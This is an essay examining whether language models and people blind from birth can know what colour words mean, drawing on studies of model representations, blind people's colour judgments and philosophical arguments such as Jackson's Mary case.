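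The match was still weak. In samples of 122 English descriptions, it peaked at between 0.20 and 0.26 for the five models, mostly in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the later layers specialise in predicting the next word, which doesn't require keeping turquoise close to green.

Descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "green" or "red" did much better than the rest, with peaks of 0.31 to 0.41 compared with 0.07 to 0.10. People had also given some of the colours figurative names, such as "garden's darkest night", and the researchers concluded that these carry less information about how a colour looks. Even a sighted reader would have trouble choosing the right shade from such a name.

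Part of the match may come from words that the descriptions share. In three of the five models, the match was strongest before the first layer, when a description was represented by the average of the numbers for its words. At that stage "dark green" and "light green" are bound to be similar, because both contain "green". A model could match partly for this reason, even if it didn't represent green as closer to blue than to red.

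The same doubt applies to the study's most impressive figure. Using one model's internal numbers, a simple classifier correctly identified whether a description was of a warm or a cool colour 96.7% of the time. It could have done this largely by learning which colour words go with which label. That verbal skill is useful, but it requires much less than a map of colour space. Loyola and colleagues also argue that layers that match CIELAB more closely do better on such tasks, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, so the evidence for this is thin.

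The models' colour patterns resembled each other across languages more than they resembled CIELAB. When Loyola and colleagues compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages, the match started at 0.60 to 0.71 and fell to 0.29 to 0.56 by the last layer. They conclude that the models mostly learn how people talk about colour, which is partly the same in different languages, and only to a small degree how colours look.

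CIELAB may be too strict a standard for models, or the wrong one. In the study by Kawakita and colleagues, it matched only four of 93 colours with people's own judgments, so a model could differ from CIELAB and still be close to people. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) criticises tests of colour knowledge more broadly. Some compare a model with a colour space, while others use similarity ratings, sets of categories or performance on a task. None of them captures at once where the categories lie, how good an example of a category each colour is, and how far neighbouring categories overlap. A person needs some knowledge of all three to describe a turquoise jug as "sort of green".

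### How much a colour phrase can say

Some of what a model fails to learn may be missing from the text itself. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) derived an upper limit on how well any reader could work out what a speaker meant from the words alone.

Suppose a farmer grows four shades of lettuce, mentions each equally often, and calls them all "green". A listener who hears only the word can do no better than guess, and will get the shade right a quarter of the time. The general formula is

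p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(m − 1)

where p is the chance of being right and m is the number of possible meanings. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words, in bits, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. With four equally likely shades, m is 4 and H(M|U) is 2 bits. If p is 0.25, then H₂(p) is 0.81 and the right-hand side is 1 − 1.19/1.58, which is also 0.25. No other value of p satisfies the formula, so it gives the same answer as common sense. Cheng and Cotterell extended it to continuous ranges of meaning, such as colours, by counting a guess as correct if it is close enough.

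The researchers tested it on records of a game in which two players see the same three colour chips and one describes a chip so that the other can click on it. They gave six models only the descriptions from 38,975 successful rounds, then tried to recover the colours from the models' internal numbers. For the tolerance they highlight, the limit was 70%, and every model fell short of it. The limit was the same for the three models that had trained on images as well as text.

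This is a limit of the phrases, so it applies to sighted people too. Someone who hears "the green one" over the phone doesn't know which shade of green it is. The players succeeded because they could see the chips, and a speaker only has to say enough to tell one chip from the other two. Most writing about colour also leaves out the exact shade. A gardener who wrote "the green ones aren't ready yet" may have been looking at particular tomatoes without describing their shade. A model can learn from millions of such sentences that unripe tomatoes are green and still have little information about which shade of green they are.

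### Whether images make the difference

If seeing matters, models trained on images should do better at whatever depends on sight. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023; later version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested this with ratings of 4,442 words. People had rated the words on 18 scales, including how pleasant they are, how easy they are to imagine, and how much one experiences the thing through each sense or by moving each part of the body. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same words on the same scales.

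| Correlation with people's ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion, salience and imagery scales (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and movement scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did worse on the sensory and movement scales than on the others. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales more closely related to the visual scale, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images caused this improvement and also helped with related areas such as touch.

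This is suggestive, but the two models differed in more than images, and OpenAI published little about the other differences. GPT-3.5 may also be unusually bad at such ratings. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) gave several models a similar task and found that their ratings were generally close to people's, with larger models closer, except for GPT-3.5. If so, part of GPT-4's improvement did not come from images.

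Other results also suggest that images contribute little to what these models know about colour. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average of the older models by 0.15 on colour, but also by 0.16 on musical pitch, which pictures presumably don't teach. They attribute the improvement to richer training on text. Abdou and colleagues briefly tested two early models trained on images or video and found no major differences from the text-only ones. Kawakita and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people slightly less well when given patches of colour instead of hex codes.

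Rating how much one experiences "red" by sight is an odd test of knowing red, because anyone who has learned that red is a colour can give it a high score for sight and a low one for smell. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) went beyond ratings by repeating two experiments in which people listed the properties of concepts. It found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 recent models in how they grounded abstract concepts. That result doesn't concern colour, but it makes matching ratings weaker evidence that people and current models understand words in the same way.

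The best way to find out what images add would be to train two models identically, except that one also gets images. That is expensive, and the leading companies have little reason to do it. As Cheng and Cotterell point out, the most capable language models no longer learn from text alone, but also from people's judgments of their answers and usually from images, so testing them can't show what can be learned from text alone. The remaining text-only models are mostly smaller, so when one fails, it is unclear whether the cause is its size or the lack of images. A text-only model may also learn from text written by an image-trained model, and so indirectly gain some of what that model learned from images.

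### Whether the models copy what people say

A model may also do well because people have written the answers down. The web is full of statements such as "teal is a bluish green", charts of matching paints, and lists of hex codes with their names. It also contains experimental results, and the colour ratings that Marjieh and colleagues tried to predict came from an older published study. Each of their prompts also included three human ratings as examples.

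Several of the studies guard against the simplest forms of copying. Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour codes, so a model couldn't rely on codes it had memorised. Hex codes contain the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could roughly estimate how different two colours are by arithmetic, but Kawakita and colleagues showed that such formulas don't match people's judgements as closely as GPT-4 does. Marjieh and colleagues collected new human ratings for pitch and for spoken consonants, which no model could have seen in training. GPT-4's pitch ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, so a model can score highly without a published table of answers.

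None of this rules out a more general kind of copying, in which a model combines thousands of sighted people's remarks about which colours go together, clash or look alike. Models probably learn most of what they know about colour this way. That would be a serious objection to a claim that a mind without sight had worked out the colour wheel by itself, but Marjieh and colleagues claim only that models give a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains. This bound can come from explicit statements or subtle statistics. However, GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its score could exceed what language alone provides. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 give a safer, lower bound.

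Copying doesn't count against verbal competence either, since children also learn colour words from other people. By this standard, models trained only on text already had part of the skill in 2021. They captured roughly which colours are alike and the usual colours of some things. It is unclear how precise such models can become without images, because the only really close match with people came from GPT-4, which may have been trained on images as well as text.

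### From colour codes to coloured blocks

A text-only model that knows hex codes can name a colour from its code, which can look like recognising the colour. If the farmer held a colour meter to one of the twenty plastic blocks and read out "#2E8B57", the model could answer "green" at once, whereas the robot would first need to learn from many labelled readings. Text can therefore teach nearly everything about sorting the blocks except how to get the reading, which still takes a meter, a camera or a person who can see.

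The results from colour-blind participants make it hard to believe that GPT-4's 85 matches are a sign that it shares people's experience of colour. Some readers may see them that way, since Kawakita and colleagues took their method from research on whether one person's red is the same as another's. But the colour-blind participants' similarity judgments lined up with those of people with typical vision for only seven colours out of 93, though they were looking at the colours and GPT-4 was reading codes. If this kind of agreement measured knowledge of how colours look, GPT-4 would know far better than a colour-blind gardener what a ripe lemon looks like to most people, even though the gardener sees yellow perfectly well. GPT-4 can predict that people will find the lemon more like a lime than a plum, and it could make the same prediction whether or not it experiences anything in doing so.

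## People blind from birth who talk about colour

The closest human counterpart to the farmer's robot is someone totally blind from birth, who has heard colour words all her life without seeing any colours. Locke told a story about a blind man who had studied books and questioned his friends about the names of colours, and who boasted one day that he now understood what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what scarlet was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

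Locke took this as proof that words can't convey a simple idea. He thought shape was different because people can also learn about it by touch. According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), he held that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, but not its colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think that "yellow" referred to their texture.

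The blind man's answer was less foolish than Locke made it sound. For *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked sighted people and people born blind to match tones of different pitch to colour names. Both groups matched them consistently and in similar ways, except that the blind participants didn't distinguish red from green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. So Locke's blind man may have picked up an association that his friends shared.

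The blind man probably didn't know how scarlet looks. But his friend asked him only one question, and never found out whether he knew that scarlet is closer to pink than to green, or why someone might want a scarlet coat.

### A blind child's colour words

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked a blind girl called Kelli many more questions, and described her in *Language and Experience* (1985). At four, Kelli knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She could have memorised these facts, as sighted toddlers learn to say "yellow banana", but according to Kim and colleagues, she also knew that physical things have colours while ideas don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. So she didn't make the mistake about marigolds that Locke expected.

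Landau and Gleitman also studied Kelli's use of the word "look". When asked to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards, but Kelli raised her hands. When the researchers told her to touch something without looking at it, she only tapped it, but when they let her look, she explored it with her fingers. She understood "look" to mean exploring with her hands, which was how she examined things.

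She couldn't do the same for "green", because touch can't detect colour. Whatever she knew about green had to come from what other people said, directly or by inference.

### Which colours are alike

Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper tested whether blind adults know how colours resemble one another. In an early version of their study, they asked six adults blind from birth and 14 sighted adults to compare nine colour names in all 36 pairs. They used *multidimensional scaling*, a procedure that places the names on a map so that the pairs people judge most alike lie closest together. The sighted people's judgments produced the colour circle, but the blind people's produced only two clusters, with red, orange, yellow and gold in one and the cooler colours in the other.

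Marmor (1978) got a different result in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*. She recruited 48 students from colleges around New York. A third were sighted, a third had become totally blind at an average age of about 15, and a third had been totally blind since the age of six months or earlier. They ranked the same 36 pairs of colour names from most to least similar. This time all three groups' rankings produced a colour circle. The early-blind group's circle differed from the others only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

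The average hides large differences between people, though:

| Group of 16 students | Variation in judgments that a flat map explained | Students for whom it explained over half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sighted | 79% | 16 |
| Blind from about 15 | 72% | 15 |
| Blind from infancy | 44% | 7 |

The group's map explained 83% of the variation in judgments for the early-blind student it fitted best, about as much as for a typical sighted student, and 8% for the early-blind student it fitted worst. In both the blind and sighted groups, students with higher verbal IQ scores tended to fit their group's map better.

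Someone who had memorised the order of the rainbow could reconstruct much of the circle without knowing anything else about colour. Marmor therefore asked the students how they made their judgments. Five of the early-blind students had thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel, and ten had not. Both groups produced a circle, and those who used the rainbow did no better. A few remembered learning about the spectrum in science lessons, but most said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or from advice on what to wear.

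The final version of the earlier study, Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), still put every totally blind participant outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Marmor suggested that six people might have been too few to show how much blind people can know, and her own results support this. If fewer than half of her early-blind students fitted the circle well, a group of six could easily have consisted mostly of people who didn't. Her participants were also college students with above-average verbal scores, so they may have known more about colour than most blind people.

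Shepard and Cooper also tested colour-blind participants. Their judgments of colour names produced the normal circle, but when they compared the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They knew from language that red and green are very different, although they couldn't see much of the difference. Even a *rod monochromat*, a person who has no working cones and sees no hues, judged the names in a way that came close to normal.

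Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis looked for such differences on a wider range of questions in *Seeing colour through language* (2021). They asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, happy to sad and unripe to ripe. Some of the blind participants gave nearly the same ratings as sighted people, and others did not. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (2021), van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan reanalysed the data and calculated how closely the members of each group agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Even the sighted participants agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49, while the blind participants scored 0.35.

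### Which things have which colours

A person can know that green is closer to blue than to red without knowing that frogs are green. To test knowledge of facts like the second, Kim and colleagues gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or in Braille, and asked them to sort the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using the probability that two labels picked at random for the same pile would match. If nine people call a pile "white" and one calls it "cream", the probability is (9 × 8)/(10 × 9), or 0.8. If blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe.

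| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of description, from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation of one sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of one blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The results were the opposite of this prediction. Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, even though it was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind participants' piles showed no such pattern.

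Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what animals look like from what kind of animal they are. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was shaped least like the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily. This kind of inference doesn't work for colour, since polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common apart from being white.

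Other explanations are possible. Kim and colleagues admit that they can't rule out Locke's view that a blind person who hears that polar bears are white can only link one word to another. They also mention that people might rarely talk about the colours of animals, but say they know of no evidence for this. The reporting bias that Paik and colleagues later measured for everyday objects makes it more plausible that people rarely mention animals' colours. A sighted person can describe a pile of cards as "white" but go for years without telling anyone that sheep are white.

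Animals may also be an especially hard case, because people talk more about the colours of food. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, all but a few of the blind participants in a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables. However, they didn't use colour when sorting fruit and vegetables into groups. A blind person may know that bananas and lemons are both yellow without considering that a reason to group them together.

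### Why things have the colours they do

Blind and sighted adults, however, gave similar answers to questions about how colour works. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. They agreed that natural things of one kind tend to share a colour, and that manufactured things of one kind vary in colour unless the colour serves a purpose.

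The blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast between lemons and cars than the sighted ones did. The researchers also described invented objects that an explorer had found on a remote island, so that participants couldn't rely on remembered facts. The two groups made much the same distinctions for these objects. According to the science writer Emma Barratt, Kim and colleagues concluded that people who share a culture develop similar intuitive theories of colour, whether or not they can see, and can apply them to new objects.

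Such a theory can be right even when a particular fact is wrong. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind participant believed polar bears are black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work in 2025 in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various manufactured objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting in the other. Blind and sighted people both guessed more colours for the first kind, and the effect was the same size in both groups.

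The explanations differed more than the numbers. Sighted people often mentioned fairy-tale books they owned, while a blind participant pointed out that these books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. This good reasoning about people leads to the right answer without any memory of seeing such a book.

But this kind of knowledge is mostly about colour in general. Someone could judge that stop signs all match and that children's books are colourful while knowing only that people can see colour from a distance and use it to tell things apart. To know how green differs from red, a person also needs to know which things are green and which colours green resembles, and blind people's knowledge of both is patchier.

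### Colour words in the brain

Two brain-imaging studies suggest that people can store knowledge of colour in more than one form. *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (BPS Research Digest, 2019) describes one in which Ella Striem-Amit, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues recorded brain activity while people listened to words. Some words named things that both blind and sighted people can perceive, such as "cup". Others named things only sighted people can perceive, such as "red" and "rainbow", and the rest were abstract. The brains of people born blind appeared to process the colour words more like abstract words.

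In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang and colleagues looked for brain regions where the patterns of activity for two fruits or vegetables were more alike if the two had similar colours. Some regions, including ones involved in seeing colour, showed this only in sighted people. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe showed it in both sighted people and people who had been blind from birth or early childhood.

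Sighted people seem to have two kinds of knowledge about colour, one that depends on seeing and a more abstract kind that they share with blind people. This fits the theory that conceptual role is only one aspect of meaning. But brain scans can't show whether the visual knowledge is part of the meaning of "green" or something extra that sighted people know about the colour.

### How word statistics could teach colour

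A blind person could learn from conversation that grass is green, but it is harder to see how she would learn that blue is cold or red is aggressive, since people don't often say so. Van Paridon and colleagues investigated whether patterns in ordinary text contain these associations.

They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Suppose a very small text yields these counts:

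| Word | Times near "fire" | Times near "ice" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 3 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | 3 |
| red | 4 | 2 |
| blue | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting the numbers for "cold" from those for "hot" gives (2, −2), a direction that points from cold to hot. The cosine of the angle between this direction and a colour's numbers measures how far the colour leans towards hot. For "red" it is (2 × 4 − 2 × 2)/(√8 × √20), or 0.32, and for "blue" it is −0.32. "Red" and "hot" are linked because both occur near "fire", even if they never appear next to each other in the text.

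The real embeddings had 300 numbers per word. Van Paridon and colleagues used them to calculate where the nine colours fell on Saysani's 17 scales, then compared the results with people's ratings. Embeddings trained on fiction predicted the ratings best. For each standard deviation increase in the text measure, sighted people's ratings rose by 0.68 standard deviations and blind people's by 0.46. The predictions were only slightly weaker after the researchers allowed for a few very strong associations, such as "green" with "unripe".

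In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan traced where in the text these associations came from. They deleted every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "his lips were blue with cold". This removed about 1% of the text and made no measurable difference to how well the embeddings predicted people's ratings. They then asked 100 students for words that go with both a colour and an adjective, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe, and deleted the sentences containing the most common answers. This made the predictions much worse.

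That deletion removed 31% of the text, but the loss of text alone doesn't seem to explain why the embeddings got worse. Deleting sentences that contained words closely related to the colours and adjectives removed 80% of the text and did less damage. This suggests that linking words such as "banana", "snow" and "tomato" carry much of the information. A blind child could hear about ripe bananas one day and yellow bananas the next, and come to associate yellow with ripeness without anyone stating the connection.

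This shows that the information is in the language, but not that blind people learn it this way. If people pick up colour associations from patterns like those in fiction, those who read more fiction might match the patterns more closely. Van Paridon and colleagues found no such effect among 100 sighted students, though their backgrounds may have been too similar for one to show. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* recommends a more direct test, in which researchers would control how often people encounter a colour with a concept and then measure what they learn.

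Word statistics also don't easily explain what blind people don't know. According to Hauptman and colleagues, text-trained GPT-4 answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink, whereas only half of the blind participants in earlier work said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white. Reporting bias sometimes leads smaller language models to call bananas green, a mistake that blind people don't seem to make. People evidently don't absorb everything that text contains. They also don't just repeat the most frequent phrase, perhaps because they realise why a speaker would mention that a banana is green.

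### How far the comparison with a machine goes

Xie and Alanwar compare a text-only model to a person born blind, since both have to learn about appearance from language and can learn a lot that way. The comparison is also a strong argument against some objections to the farmer's robot. If a blind greengrocer tells a customer that the peas are green, she is talking about the same colour as everyone else. Few people would say that her word refers to nothing, or that she doesn't understand the sentence. So a machine's inability to see green isn't enough to show that its word "green" is meaningless.

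But she would do no better than the robot with the farmer's twenty blocks. Marmor made this point about her early-blind students, who had learned how colour words relate to one another but had no way to learn by sight which things the words apply to. She expected them to be unable to point to the right colours even if they suddenly gained sight.

In other respects the greengrocer has much more to build on than a text-only model. She can feel heat and cold, so when she learns that red is a warm colour, she can connect it with something she has felt, whereas the model can connect "red" only with other words. In Harnad's terms, she has grounded thousands of words directly and can use them to understand descriptions of colour. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people's knowledge differs from sighted people's in details that reflect their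 own experience of moving and sensing. When asked to act out concepts silently, blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big or distant to handle, but about as many for objects that people pick up and use.

She also knows what it is like to sense a quality. She has heard higher and lower notes and felt rougher and smoother surfaces, so she can understand that colours might also resemble each other to different degrees. Locke's blind man relied on such knowledge when he compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. The farm robot gets some of the same information about sounds and surfaces from its microphone and hands, which makes it more like her than a chatbot is, although it may not feel anything when it uses them.

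Shepard and Cooper thought that innate brain structure might contribute to people's ideas of colour, along with language and visual experience. If so, a blind person's colour circle could come partly from a brain that evolved in animals with colour vision, and it would be weaker evidence of what a machine could learn from words. But Marmor's most and least successful early-blind students presumably inherited much the same brain structure, so it can't be sufficient on its own.

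A language model has the advantage of far more text. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, at least a thousand times fewer than a large language model trains on. Hauptman and colleagues also gave their task about colourful objects to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its guesses had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual blind people and of individual sighted people. It too guessed more colours for fairy-tale books than for instruction manuals, but its explanation for the manuals began with what "most I've seen" look like, whereas the blind participants reasoned about what manuals are for. A machine and a blind person can therefore reach similar answers without having learned them in the same way, so success by one doesn't guarantee that the other could succeed.

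Blind people also have their own reasons to learn about colour. In the interviews reported in *Non-visual colour*, people who had never seen colours knew a lot about them, had favourites, and used what they knew to take part in the sighted world. But colour was more abstract to them than to people who had once seen it, and it didn't matter much in their private lives. Caramazza, quoted in BPS Research Digest, compares a blind person's understanding of "red" to anyone's understanding of "justice", which people also learn about by hearing and reading. The comparison fits the brain scans, but a blind child usually learns the word "red" from people who have seen the colour, whereas nobody learns "justice" from someone who has seen it.

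## A colour scientist who has never seen colour

Blind people learn a great deal about colour from conversation, but none of them has heard everything there is to say about it. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Frank Jackson (1982) imagined someone who had, and argued that she would still have something to learn.

Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky reach the retina, what they do to the brain, and how the brain makes the lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that if someone let her out, or gave her a colour television, she would learn something about the world and about how people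 experience it.

The same paper contains a less famous case that puts the reader in the position of the farmer's robot. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone blindfolds him and shuffles them, he sorts them into the same two groups again. He says that they have two colours, red₁ and red₂, which look as different to him as yellow and blue. His eyes separate two bands of wavelengths that other people's eyes do not. A friend could question Fred for years, learn to use "red₁" in conversation, and even build a meter that sorted the tomatoes as Fred does, but would still not know what the extra colour looks like. Jackson added that if surgeons could give everyone eyes like Fred's, people would be excited to find out.

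### The knowledge argument

Jackson's target was *physicalism*, the view that the world is entirely physical. He counted as physical everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything that follows from it about what causes what. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, follows the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin in spelling out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

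1. In the room, Mary has complete physical knowledge of human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. There is something to know about human colour vision that she can't know until she leaves.
4. So there are facts about it that she can't know until she leaves.
5. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, explained that the argument is mainly about what Mary knows of other people. Before her release she had never experienced red, so there were no facts about her own experience of it for her to know. But other people's experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her. Jackson also denied that the argument depends on whether Mary can imagine red. If the physical facts were all the facts, she would know what seeing red is like and wouldn't need to imagine it.

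Mary's case matters to the question about "green" even if the argument against physicalism fails. It is enough that Mary lacks something while she is in the room, which many physicalists accept. If she lacks it despite knowing all of vision science, then the farmer's robot, which knows far less, presumably lacks it too. Mary even has two advantages over the robot, since she has seen black, white and grey, and her brain evolved for colour vision. But philosophers disagree about what she lacks, and their answers have different consequences for a machine that can only ask questions.

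### New abilities or a new acquaintance

One answer is that Mary gains abilities and no new facts. David Lewis credited this idea to Laurence Nemirow and developed it in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), using the example of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite doesn't know what it tastes like, and lessons in chemistry or physiology won't help. Lewis thought the first mouthful gives them the ability to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict, for example, whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) added the ability to remember it. We don't expect lectures to impart such abilities, so it isn't surprising that Mary's didn't.

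Lewis illustrated this with an imaginary machine. One part, a data bank, stores what people tell it, reasons with that information and answers questions. The other part recognises patterns by making a template of each pattern it meets and comparing later ones with it. We have no reason to expect that the machine could make a template from a description in its data bank. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, or has the information in a form it can't use, but it isn't missing any facts.

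The farm robot is close to being Lewis's data bank. In his view, it lacks the abilities to recognise, imagine and remember green, and knowing what green looks like consists only of such abilities. This makes the robot's problem look like one of engineering. A colour sensor would let it recognise green, but a machine that could only sort blocks by colour still couldn't imagine or remember green.

Jackson objected to the ability view. Suppose that Mary once heard a lecture about whether anyone can know what goes on in other minds. After her release she looks at a tomato and thinks she now knows what other people experience when they look at one. Then she remembers the lecture and starts to doubt it. She must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people, because her own abilities are the same throughout and she doesn't doubt them. Jackson admitted that this isn't a proof. Another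 difficulty is that people see far more shades than they can remember. Someone looking through a paint chart knows what a particular green is like while looking at it, but may not be able to pick it out or picture it ten minutes later.

Critics may also be attacking a stronger claim than Lewis made. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, complains that almost everyone takes Lewis to mean that knowing what red is like involves no factual knowledge of any kind. Lewis used "information" in a special sense, where getting information means ruling out some way the world might have been.

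Paul Churchland suggested that the argument confuses two kinds of knowledge. Mary has knowledge by description of colour experiences but lacks knowledge by acquaintance, roughly as someone who has read every guidebook to Budapest may still not know the city. Jackson replied that his argument depends only on whether Mary's knowledge, of whatever kind, left anything out.

Churchland also argued that if Jackson's argument worked, it would refute Jackson's own position. Mary could watch black-and-white lectures by a dualist, someone who thinks experiences have non-physical qualities, and she would still learn something when she left the room. Jackson answered that Mary could learn some things about these qualities from such lectures, but not everything. For example, she could learn that the quality people call "yellow" differs from the one they call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from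 black. So he thought a learner could know how colours are related to one another without knowing how any of them looks.

If Churchland is right, the robot can't get what it lacks by asking better questions, because answers can't supply acquaintance with green. A camera would help only if the robot experienced something when using it. Still, the robot's beliefs about green could all be true and complete.

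### An old fact under a new concept

Many physicalists now say that Mary does gain new knowledge, but of a fact she already knew. Someone can know that Mark Twain was a writer without knowing that Samuel Clemens was, even though they were the same man and the same fact makes both beliefs true. In the room, Mary knows that tomatoes cause a certain state in people's brains. Outside, she learns that tomatoes cause *this* experience, which these physicalists take to be the same brain state. She has a new way of thinking about it, which philosophers call a *phenomenal concept*. According to Ball, Brian Loar thought such concepts were based on the ability to recognise a quality when one experiences it. Others think that a phenomenal concept works like a quotation, by including a sample of the experience.

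David Papineau describes an older kind of physicalist, who thought that Mary had every concept of experience available to her in the room. Most physicalists now concede that she lacked one. On their view, the farm robot could in principle know every fact about green and still be unable to think about it the way sighted people can. The remaining question is whether that way of thinking is part of knowing what "green" means.

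### Whether Mary already has the concept

Derek Ball denies that there are any phenomenal concepts. Michael Tye has argued for a similar conclusion, although in 1995 he had written that nobody could have such a concept without having had the experience. If they are right, Mary already has the concept of seeing red before she sees anything red.

Ball distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, which is the set of beliefs a person associates with the concept. Putnam had the concept of an elm despite his thin conception of elms, since he could wonder whether there were any in the park. Ball defines a phenomenal concept as a concept of a quality involved in some type of experience, where a human being can normally have the concept only after an experience of that type. The word "normally" allows for exceptions such as brain surgery and miracles, but the definition mentions only human beings,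 so strictly it doesn't cover robots.

Ball argues that Jackson needs phenomenal concepts as much as the physicalists do. He uses another of Nida-Rümelin's characters, Marianna, who also grew up without colour. Her captors first let her into a room splashed with unlabelled paints. She can look at one splash and wonder, "Is this what it's like to see red?" She can't tell, but only because she doesn't know what the paint is made of or what light it reflects. With those physical facts, she could work out the answer. Mary has all the physical facts, so she can't be ignorant for lack of evidence. There must be a thought she can't even entertain, and the best explanation that would help Jackson is that she lacks one of the concepts in it.

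But Mary doesn't seem to lack the concept, because she can pick it up from other people. Burge's patient was wrong about where arthritis can occur, but he and his doctor could still agree that he had it in his ankles, so they must have shared the concept. Mary can likewise agree with people outside that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C, an example Alter gives in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*. If she shares this belief with them, she already has the concept of seeing red, so her release can't give it to her.

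Torin Alter accepts that Mary can get the concept this way, but thinks she still hasn't mastered it. He compares Joe, who has heard of atoms and molecules but couldn't begin to explain them, with Josie, an expert chemist. Both may know that water is H₂O, but only Josie understands what she knows. Similarly, someone who has only heard people mention prime numbers can think about them, but couldn't prove that there are infinitely many. Alter proposes that experience gives Mary mastery of a concept she already had. Mastery comes in degrees and doesn't require perfection, but he says that Mary in her room has nothing close to the mastery that ordinary sighted people have.

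Ball replied in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that Alter's defence fails and that the general nature of mastery suggests no defence of this kind could succeed.

Most of these philosophers are discussing concepts of experiences, such as the concept of seeing green. But the word "green" normally describes objects, such as lettuces. A customer who asks for green beans is talking about the colour of the beans, not about anyone's experience. So even if there is a further concept that can only be learned through experience, it may be the concept of seeing green. In that case, the farm robot could lack it and still know what "green" means.

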